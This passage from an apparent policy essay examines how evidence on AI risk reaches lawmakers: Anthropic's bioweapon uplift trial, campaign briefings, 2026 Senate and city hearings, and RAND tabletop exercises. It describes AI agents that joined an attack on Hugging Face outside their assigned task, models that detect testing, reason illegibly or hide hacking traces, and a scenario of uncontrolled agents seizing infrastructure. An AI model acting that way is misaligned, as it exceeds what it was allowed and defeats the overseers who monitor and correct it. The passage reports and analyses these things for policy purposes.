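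The internet group scored 25% and the Claude group 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points, according to *Claude 4*, an online primer. Claude multiplied the score by about 2.53. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 and decided that the result was too close to rule out the danger. With the internet group at 25%, the Claude group would have needed 70% to reach the threshold. That was within its margin of 50% to 76%, so the trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

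Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections and that it might later remove them. It also reported that Opus 4 and a smaller model had made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", according to The Stack, a technology news site.

| Version | What remains | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's documents | Scores, threshold, critical errors, provisional decision | |
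| Full text of the International Report | No definitive evidence of danger, mixed results from trials, practical barriers | Scores, number of participants, critical errors |
| Executive summary | Developers could not exclude help to novices, and the effect of practical barriers is hard to assess | Company names, lack of definitive evidence, mixed results from trials |
| Page of main developments | Tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Practical barriers |
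| Press release | The same | The same |
| Australian government summary | Cyberattacks, as the example of malicious use | The whole statement about biological weapons |

An official who checks the summary against the full text will still miss some of the most useful details. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's results as a "real-world uplift study" in which AI gave substantial help. They criticise earlier studies for their small samples but do not mention that Anthropic's groups had at most ten people, or that the participants only wrote plans. They do add that larger studies are needed.

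The executive summary also broadens the statement to cover chemical weapons, although Anthropic's trial was about biological weapons and the full text acknowledges that researchers have studied chemical risks less. It leaves out qualifiers too. The page of developments refers to "meaningfully" helping novices, whereas the executive summary refers only to assisting them. Anthropic later wrote that it could no longer "confidently rule out" such help, but the International Report's executive summary omits the word "confidently", which its introduction includes.

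The press release, which AAP also carried, keeps the admission that tests could not rule out the danger. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* opens with "increasing and emerging concerns" about biological weapons, which sounds like a finding that the danger has grown. The opening of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls existing safety measures inadequate, while the executive summary describes safeguards as improving but still limited. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* covers Opus 4 itself and begins with terrorists who might engineer a pandemic. Perrigo does not mention until the seventh paragraph that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky.

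A company's finding that it "could not rule out" a risk depends on the test as well as the model. A test with two participants could not rule out any risk, however harmless the model was. A company that runs no test never has to publish such a finding. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven AI companies and listed only Anthropic's. Ministers who hear about one company's inconclusive trial should not assume that the other six have safer models.

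Keeping the main limits takes little space. An official could write:

In 2025 at least three developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. In a trial by Anthropic, groups of eight to ten people wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Those with AI scored 63%, compared with 25% for those without it. A later laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant difference between those with and without AI in completing the core tasks.

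### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help governments with the evidence dilemma. New models appear faster than evidence about AI's risks, so governments that act early may entrench poor measures, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

Part of the delay is scientific. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it did something, and good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. The models' benchmark scores stayed similar, so a regulator looking only at those scores would have missed the problem. The other causes are commercial and institutional. Developers keep much of the evidence to themselves, competition rewards speed, and governments adapt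 slowly.

Careful studies take time, so their evidence also tends to be about old models, as it was in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. A minister who waits a year for such a study may get reliable findings that apply to the previous year's models.

Whether to buy a safeguard now or wait for a study depends on how large the danger is and what the study would show. Suppose a safeguard costs £30 million a year and has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it halves a 1% yearly chance of a £10 billion disaster, which reduces expected losses by £50 million a year. Buying it now is therefore worth 0.4 × £50 million, or £20 million, in the first year. That is less than the £30 million cost, so if a cheap one-year study would show whether the safeguard works, the minister should wait. If the yearly chance of disaster is 2%, buying now is worth £40 million, and the minister should buy the safeguard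 while the study runs.

Some measures fall between acting and waiting. Anthropic put its stronger protections in place while it continued testing, and kept the option of removing them. Governments can give a rule an expiry date, or write one that applies only once a model passes a set level of capability. They can also require developers to report incidents, which produces the missing evidence.

The usual objection to temporary rules is that they become permanent once officials and companies have organised their work around them. That is a good reason to set in advance the review date and the evidence that will decide whether the rules continue, but a weaker reason to do nothing. Voluntary precautions, by contrast, are too easy for a company to drop. Perrigo notes that Anthropic judges its own compliance with its policy and faces no outside penalty for breaking it. The dilemma is hardest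 when one of the choices cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a government can repeal a reporting rule.

### Five questions for anyone proposing a policy

The Federation of American Scientists takes a different approach in the booklet it produced with the Future of Life Institute. It recommends policies, including early-warning indicators tied to decisions and faster development of defences. It also gives officials five questions to put to anyone who proposes a policy. In slightly shortened form, they are:

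1. Who or what is the relevant actor: humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
2. What evidence are you relying on?
3. Are you mainly worried about an accident, misuse or loss of control?
4. What evidence would change your mind?
5. Do you expect that evidence to arrive before the chance to act has passed?

Suppose a campaigner tells a minister that the government should ban developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models, because tests cannot rule out that these models would meaningfully help novices.

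This claim is about a novice using an AI system. If the campaigner is instead worried about trained scientists, tests on novices are the wrong evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which group AI helps more.

The evidence consists mostly of benchmarks, Anthropic's small trial of written plans, and a larger laboratory trial that found no significant effect on its main measure. The campaigner would also have to explain why the ban on publishing covers only the largest general-purpose models and leaves specialised biological AI tools available. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best such tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 specialised tools.

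The worry is misuse. Keeping weights private might also make it easier to shut down a system that nobody controls, but the campaigner would need separate evidence to show this.

The fourth question exposes a flaw in the proposal. No trial can completely rule out that AI helps novices, so a ban that lasts until one does would never end. The campaigner could instead name a result that would end the ban, such as convincing evidence that AI less than doubles novices' success rate. If the 6.6% success rate without AI in the laboratory trial is typical, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, about four times as many as that trial had.

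That evidence would probably arrive late. The laboratory trial took at least six months from its first sessions to publication, and freely downloadable models may catch up with the best closed ones in about that time. A stronger proposal would hold back such a model's weights for a fixed period while a large trial runs, and state in advance which result would end the delay.

The questions are therefore useful for finding faults in a proposal, but they don't cover what burdens the policy would impose or whether it would work, and a minister needs to know both. Here, the burden would fall partly on scientists who use open models for medical research, and developers in other countries might publish similar models anyway. Officials should add both questions, and put all seven to the booklet's writers too.

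### What readers cannot check

Even the 221-page text omits some evidence. Governments often classify data on how states might use AI to develop weapons. Researchers also withhold biological details that could help an attacker (information hazards). Testing people on actual weapons development could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some developers do not publish their results.

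Leaving out laboratory methods makes the public safer and takes almost nothing useful away from ministers, who don't need a protocol to set a budget. An assessment should include the number of participants, the comparison group, the scores and the names of the graders, because they are essential for judging a trial and would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic published these details for Opus 4, which allowed outsiders to question its decision, as Epoch AI did in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Other details are harder to decide on. Anthropic reported that its testers saw substantially more risk in "certain parts" of the process of acquiring a weapon. Naming those parts would help officials decide which suppliers to watch, but it would also show an attacker where AI is most useful, so they belong in a confidential annex.

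Company redactions deserve more suspicion, because the company that decides what to remove benefits from a favourable account. Developers have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and security arrangements, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data or facts that bear directly on safety. For instance, researchers have shown that removing certain material from a model's training data can stop it from learning about biological threats, but governments often have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it did this.

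Classifying evidence can protect sources and hide gaps in a country's defences, but it also hides weak analysis. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and decided not to release it. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. It is harder to justify hiding from the public which dangers the framework covers and what counts as a pass, because legislators need both to understand what a passing result means.

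When evidence has to stay secret, an independent reader with access can check whether the public summary is fair. METR did something similar after the Hugging Face attack, but on terms that OpenAI set. A government could instead choose the reader, give that person the full record, and let them publish any disagreement. It could also state why each omission was made and which body has seen the missing material. Ministers would still have to trust someone who has seen the evidence, but they would no longer depend only on the people whose work they are judging.

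## Hearings and private briefings

In person, a legislator can interrupt a briefer, ask a basic question and judge the answer on the spot. The briefer may have 45 minutes in an office or five minutes at a witness table, and has to choose which scenario to describe, what evidence to bring and what to ask for.

### One campaign's account

The campaign group ControlAI wants binding rules for the most advanced AI systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The essay is a campaigner's account of the group's own work, based on personal impressions of the meetings and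 written partly to help others do the same.

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to strangers worked better than expected, provided the adviser kept writing when nobody answered and asked at the end of each meeting who else to contact. Lawmakers had a practical reason to accept, because an MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents, and some members of the Lords have none. Between 80% and 85% of those briefed knew AI mainly as a chatbot that could help with a speech. Several also said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

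García Martínez opens the briefing by handing over the 2023 statement on extinction with its list of signatories, explaining who Hinton and Bengio are, and pointing out the heads of the AI companies. An unknown adviser who began by claiming that AI could cause human extinction would be asked how, and would have to prove it from nothing. Some lawmakers are surprised that people who build the technology signed the statement. The briefing then turns to why the signatories are worried.

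This is a good way to get a hearing, but the statement is one sentence with no scenario, date or probability. People who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could all have signed it. A lawmaker who remembers only who signed it will have no answer when an equally eminent person disagrees.

García Martínez therefore also gives lawmakers arguments they can repeat in their own words. One is that AI is "grown, not built", because a model learns from data instead of being written line by line like ordinary software, and its developers understand little of what happens inside it. Another is a comparison with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before anyone uses them. The comparison is weakest on its most important point, how to show safety, because engineers know what load a bridge must bear, while AI developers have no agreed test of that kind. That could be a reason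 to hold AI back until a test exists, or a reason to doubt that anyone could meet the standard.

The briefers cite a 2024 paper by Apollo Research on "scheming", in which a model deceives people while pursuing some other goal. They also bring press articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that systems were safe before releasing them. The poll is evidence that political action would be popular, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

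### The questions that came back

Lawmakers raised objections that a technical audience might not. Posting as leticiagarcia (2025) on the web forum LessWrong, where the same essay appeared, García Martínez added another objection: many people assume that an AI system misbehaves only if an engineer programmed it to.

| What lawmakers said | ControlAI's reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
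| Company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Independent scientists say the same, and some staff gave up valuable shares to speak | Whether the people who are sincere are also right |
| ChatGPT is only good for recipes | Real examples of worrying behaviour in more capable systems | How often such behaviour happens outside tests |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Boards do not always prevent harm | Whether a regulator would do better |
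| Governments could not even control social media | Nobody can uninvent a technology, so governments should act before release | Which rules would work |
| An engineer must have programmed the behaviour | Developers train a model and do not write its behaviour line by line | How far better training could prevent it |

Differences between parties mattered less than García Martínez had expected. A parliamentarian's background, such as experience of writing regulation, mattered more.

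ControlAI asks lawmakers to publicly support a campaign statement that acknowledges a risk of extinction from AI and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. It asks for public support because British politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. One in three of the lawmakers, roughly two dozen, agreed. ControlAI counts this as its main success because others had warned that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording.

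The fraction leaves out lawmakers who never replied. If the campaign had approached 300 lawmakers to get its 70 meetings, the supporters would be about 8% of those approached, and they would include people chosen for their interest in AI. Signing also commits a lawmaker to much less than voting for what the campaign wants. In the LessWrong discussion, leticiagarcia describes a regulator that would license any training run above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The regulator could also ban superintelligence, AI that improves itself, and AI that accesses external systems, which, read literally, would include an assistant that books train tickets.

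One LessWrong reader concluded from the essay that if campaigners can get a public commitment by frightening legislators, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should get more. A lawmaker persuaded by one meeting may be equally open to the next visitor. The published figures do not show how many supporters stayed active, and they end in mid-May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack gave briefers a real incident to describe.

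### Four weeks of warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, posted on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). The warning included no account of how extinction would happen, and the evidence for it was what insiders believed. Coxon suggested pausing AI development as a possible solution.

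The wording of Coxon's deadline normally means about 2030, but the deadline became later when it was retold. Solender's opening sentence uses "in the next decade", and The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) uses "within a decade". Both phrases extend the deadline to 2036.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but their proposals differed widely. Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted AI to flourish and asked for prudent policymaking. A warning that does not explain how the harm would happen gives little guidance on how to prevent it, so each member could attach a preferred remedy. The warning also put some people off, including a senior Democrat who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong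 and that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them. The same lawmaker supported the select committee because it would save other members' staff from learning the subject.

Sanders then invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September, from 4 to 5 p.m. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, names the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In his letter, Sanders cited Coxon's post and promised a discussion of "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Hinton brought authority, and Cotra could describe evidence from OpenAI's own records. Sanders asked senators only to attend, but he was already promoting a pause, and none of the listed speakers was a sceptic. Privacy lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, which British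 lawmakers also valued, but it prevents outsiders from checking what the speakers said against the evidence.

The next session dealt with AI as a diplomatic problem. On 18 September, a group of 26 Democrats had asked for talks with China about AI, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that a House hearing five days later examined whether the United States and China could reach a binding, enforceable agreement that each could verify.

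Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from the Chinese Communist Party, said afterwards that neither country wins if people lose control of AI, or if misaligned AI sets off an economic, biological or nuclear crisis. This is an argument from shared interest, and it holds only if each government believes the danger is real. A treaty would also need evidence that each side could catch the other cheating. Khanna proposed joint working groups to develop the technology for this, which suggests it is not ready.

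### Kokotajlo's five minutes

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee whose work includes disaster management held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Rogue AI* (2026), a page by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, lists witnesses from METR, Apollo Research, Georgetown University and the industrial security company Dragos. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also testified. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation.

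*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the text of the five-minute talk. Kokotajlo began by saying that forecasting had been part of his job at OpenAI and that he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He could rely on this experience for his authority, whereas ControlAI's briefers rely on a list of signatures.

To explain the mechanism, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to build superintelligence and plan to get there by automating AI research. He said AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and they have started training it to do the rest of the research. He then described the Hugging Face attack, gave three reasons why people will find it harder to notice when AI systems misbehave, and made two requests.

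The order works well because each step prepares the listener for the next. By the time Kokotajlo asked for anything, senators knew who was speaking, what the companies intended and that something had already gone wrong. He also never mentioned extinction, the step that had damaged Coxon's credibility with the anonymous Democrat, and ended his chain of events at "a recipe for disaster". That makes the talk easier to accept but less useful for planning, because it didn't tell the disaster subcommittee what the disaster would be, whom it would hurt or how fast.

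### The incident, the number and the analogies

Witnesses at the Senate hearing used the Hugging Face attack as evidence, where ControlAI's briefings had used laboratory tests. Kokotajlo said that a "swarm" of about a thousand agents carried out the attack and that automated companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR gave senators fuller figures at the same hearing: OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in all, of which 1,200 were on the message board and 700 joined the attack. Kokotajlo's figure is a fair rounding of the number on the message board but somewhat high for the number that joined the attack.

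Kokotajlo's omissions matter more. He said that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway, which is true of some of them, but others refused. He also said that the models had received some training to behave well and had scored reasonably on tests of it. He did not mention that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the exercise, had set many of them impossible tasks, or had found the behaviour far rarer with the safeguards of its public product. None of this makes the incident harmless, but he could have covered it in one more sentence, and a senator who learned it later from the company might wonder what else he had omitted.

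Kokotajlo gave one probability, his guess of a 50% chance that companies will automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. A hurried listener could easily mistake this for the chance of a catastrophe. To estimate that, a senator would also need the chance that automation leads to disaster, which he did not give in the talk. The combined figure would be 5% if that chance were 10%, and 35% if it were 70%.

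Kokotajlo used familiar analogies. He said people who now manage AI workers would become like a board of directors, dependent on explanations from a company made up entirely of AI systems. Politicians know how little a board may learn about a firm from its managers, so the comparison quickly explains why human approval might mean little. It is imperfect because a board can send in outside auditors who do not depend on the managers, whereas it is in dispute whether people will have independent ways of checking AI. Kokotajlo also compared METR's access to a visit to Jurassic Park in which investigators may ask about one dead worker but not about the other escaped dinosaurs. This vividly expresses a fair complaint about the limits OpenAI set, but it also makes listeners think of monsters, which the evidence about agents chasing test scores doesn't justify.

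The three reasons for worry are that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, that their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and that they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide the traces. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research supported the second when Gallego asked him how far away AI was from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. He answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

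### What the witnesses asked for

Kokotajlo first asked for far more openness from AI companies. His second request was to move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%.

Reducing research from 50% to 10% of each company's computing power would free 40% of its capacity for customers and safety work, but it would not stop the race. If a company doubled its total computing power every year, the 10% share would exceed the old 50% share in a little over two years. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to limit the amount as well as the share, and it would need inspectors who could tell research from other uses.

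The other witnesses described different dangers and asked for different laws. Hobbhahn wanted independent testing throughout a model's development, better monitoring, and a guarantee that people can still inspect models' reasoning. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) supports the claim that abilities are outpacing safety with a test in which Claude sped up a piece of training code threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. This is strong evidence of fast progress, but it does not show that the model would misuse the ability. Apollo's work on scheming is the relevant evidence on that question.

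Paul Ohm, a law professor, pointed out that criminal law usually depends on proving human intent, which is hard when an AI agent acts unprompted. He asked Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company would pay whether or not anyone was careless. The proposal suited Hawley, who was already planning a liability bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that his position set him against much of his own party and the White House.

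Kurt Gaudette of Dragos described to senators the scenario closest to ordinary emergency planning, in which an attacker used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was making attacks on such systems faster and easier, though not necessarily creating new kinds, and that many small American utilities lack the staff to watch their networks. He asked for better sharing of information and a clear federal contact during an attack, both of which a senator could support without believing that superintelligence is possible.

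### A worst case without a number

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety that all 51 members could attend, the first of its kind since 2022. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video link under subpoena. All three warned that humanity could lose control of AI. Coxon thought this more likely than not on the current path and said it could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

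Their evidence came from inside the companies. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to find out about the Hugging Face attack. Turner described sending the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of terms meant to add safeguards to Google's contract with the Pentagon, and said that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. These accounts are useful evidence of how the companies work, and councillors could ask the companies to confirm or deny them. They are much weaker support for a figure of one in three, which the witness reached by personal judgement.

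Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified. They stressed their attention to safety and said that their systems already improve people's lives, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). They could not put a number on the worst case. No company had a sound method for producing a precise figure, so this was not necessarily evasive. The choice of witnesses may also help explain why they gave no number. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the four people the companies planned to send. Three held policy posts, and the fourth, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

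Councillors could have learned more by asking about things the companies do know, such as which test result would make them stop a release, who has the authority to stop it and how long their last serious incident went unnoticed. SpaceXAI did not send anyone despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court.

The council was considering ten bills to regulate AI in the city. A city can set rules for its own agencies and demand answers in public, but it has little power over how a company in California trains a model. The councillors could therefore do little about the scenario the researchers described, and Gaudette's water utility would have been a better match for their powers.

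### The case against the warnings

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as well-crafted tweets expressing fear of data centres and change, The Korea Daily reports, citing Bloomberg. He expected competition, industry cooperation and open communication with the government to deal with the risks. By early October President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax". The White House had announced an executive order and an agreement with companies on 29 September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Izaguirre describes the agreement's steps as voluntary and says it largely lets companies police themselves.

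Michael is right that Coxon's post offered belief, not proof. But competition is a doubtful remedy for a problem that Coxon and Kokotajlo blame on competition. Open communication had also just failed, since OpenAI disclosed the German wiki incident only after outsiders had found it. The word "hoax" goes further than scepticism, because it implies that the people giving the warnings do not believe them. Coxon resigned and gave up shares, which is good evidence that Coxon believes the warnings.

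The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, had earlier called for a clear-eyed debate on AI's risks. That is a reasonable standard, but both sides fell short of it in September, one with a post warning that everyone may die without explaining how, and the other with a joke about tweets.

The objection with the most support in Congress was about competition with China. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator, said at the hearing that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that one-sided limits would put American companies at a disadvantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson had made the same point two weeks earlier, in AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026). Gallego replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet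 and social media was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

Both sides could be right, because a government can control agents at home and still race to build better ones. The objection applies mainly to a pause by one country. It is a weak argument against incident reporting, outside testing or stronger defences at water utilities, because none of these requires the United States to fall behind. Khanna had also asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American ones in slowing down, and they had not replied by his deadline of 22 September. Their silence slightly supports Ernst's position, though a Chinese company may not be free to answer an American congressman.

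### Who gains from alarm

Critics also say that AI companies profit from frightening people, because a product that might end the world sounds valuable to investors and because large companies can afford rules that would ruin small rivals. Kokotajlo proposed a test of this charge. He noted that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have called for slower progress, and said that if they mean it, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will slow. Measuring that trend would be more useful than arguing about sincerity, because it could settle the question, but the companies hold the data.

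AI companies do not all want the same law. In mid-September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). The charge that companies are acting out of self-interest is much more plausible if they back a weak law they helped to write than if they back strict liability or a limit on research computing, both of which would cost them money.

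People who dismiss the warnings can have motives too. When Michael dismissed those from Anthropic's staff, the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Campaign groups also have an interest, since they attract attention and donors when people are worried. Almost everyone who briefs a legislator on AI has something to gain. A legislator can reasonably use motive to decide which claims to check first, but not to decide whether they are true, since a former employee with something to gain may still give an accurate account of careless code review.

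### What came afterwards, and what caused it

Khanna wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to request two formal assessments. One would examine how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and the other how well President Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks. The first is directly relevant to emergency planning, and the second to whether a treaty is realistic. A letter from a member of the minority party does not oblige the agencies to do the work.

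IANS reported the request the night before the Senate testimony, Washington time, so it was not a result of the testimony. The White House agreement also came a day before the testimony. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that same day that Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were leading the Commerce Committee's negotiations, had reached a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. Hawley's bill was already being prepared when he opened the hearing.

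Only one causal link in the sequence has written evidence. Sanders's letter to senators cited Coxon's post, so the post helped bring about the private briefing. But the Hugging Face attack had already raised concern, and Hawley had demanded details of it from OpenAI by 10 September. The attack probably prompted some of the warnings, the hearings and the bills, so they would probably have appeared close together even if none had caused another. Company heads called for a slowdown days after Coxon resigned, but the timing alone doesn't show whether he changed their minds.

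In September many Democrats told Solender that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. They won both houses in November and take control in January. Khanna has since held a "shadow hearing", which lacks the powers of an official committee hearing, on competition with China over AI and on cyber risks. His main demand there was that Congress regulate and tax AI to protect jobs and limit inequality, according to Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*. Voters have more direct experience of losing work than of losing control of AI, so the case for protecting jobs may be easier to make to them. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the change of majority will be at least as plausible an explanation as the September testimony.

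## Exercises, and what briefings change

Participants in a tabletop exercise have to choose a response while much of the information is missing, and then deal with what happens next, whereas a senator can hear testimony about rogue AI agents without deciding anything.

### How an exercise runs

Each participant takes a role, such as defence secretary or head of an AI company. An expert describes the opening situation and answers questions. A facilitator leads the group through its aims and options until it makes a recommendation. The expert then adds new information, which usually makes the crisis worse, and the group decides again. Afterwards, participants step out of their roles and discuss which early decisions they regret and what they would have needed in place.

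RAND's Infinite Potential series of exercises follows this pattern. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so busy people are more likely to come. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

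### A cyberattack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. In one run the players were all officials, and in another only one was.

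In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players still had to recommend a response, and their options included shutting down digital systems and taking military action against a suspected state.

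The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have found that AI agents carried out the attack and that no one controls them. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate. Players reviewed their first recommendations and made new ones.

What players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Part played by China |
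|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Necessary partner |

Suppose advisers think there is a 50% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that AI agents are and a 20% chance that terrorists are. If the president acts on the most likely explanation, there is a 50% chance that the United States will wrongly threaten a country whose help it needs. Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications better and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

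Players in every run also asked which systems the government could switch off, but did not know. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure before the attack reached it, but had no list of it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Private companies own most of these systems and would have to cooperate. Once players learned that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that people would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

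### How far to trust the findings

The exercise's design strongly influenced its main finding, that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly. RAND's designers hid the attacker in the first turn and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty, so players were bound to discuss it. The incompatible responses and the lack of a list of systems to shut down are more informative, because the designers did not have to put either into the story.

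Players' choices also had no effect on events, because the designers had written the second turn in advance. The agents spread whether players had isolated the data centres or prepared for war with China. The exercise can show what officials would ask for, but not whether those measures would work. RAND analysts drew the findings from notes, and no comparison group read the same scenario without playing it. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players already have some of the abilities they wanted, such as rapid attribution, which would better test how much those abilities help.

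The same problem affects RAND's biological exercises. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. That is sensible, but the same people might have put computer security first if the scenario had begun with the theft of a model.

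On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible for the real attack on Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had scheduled a wargame with members of two House committees for the same day. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) gives the game's subject as AI-enabled threats to infrastructure, including what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. The game was closed to the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked what to do if the attacker were an American company's out-of-control software.

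### Exercises with more freedom

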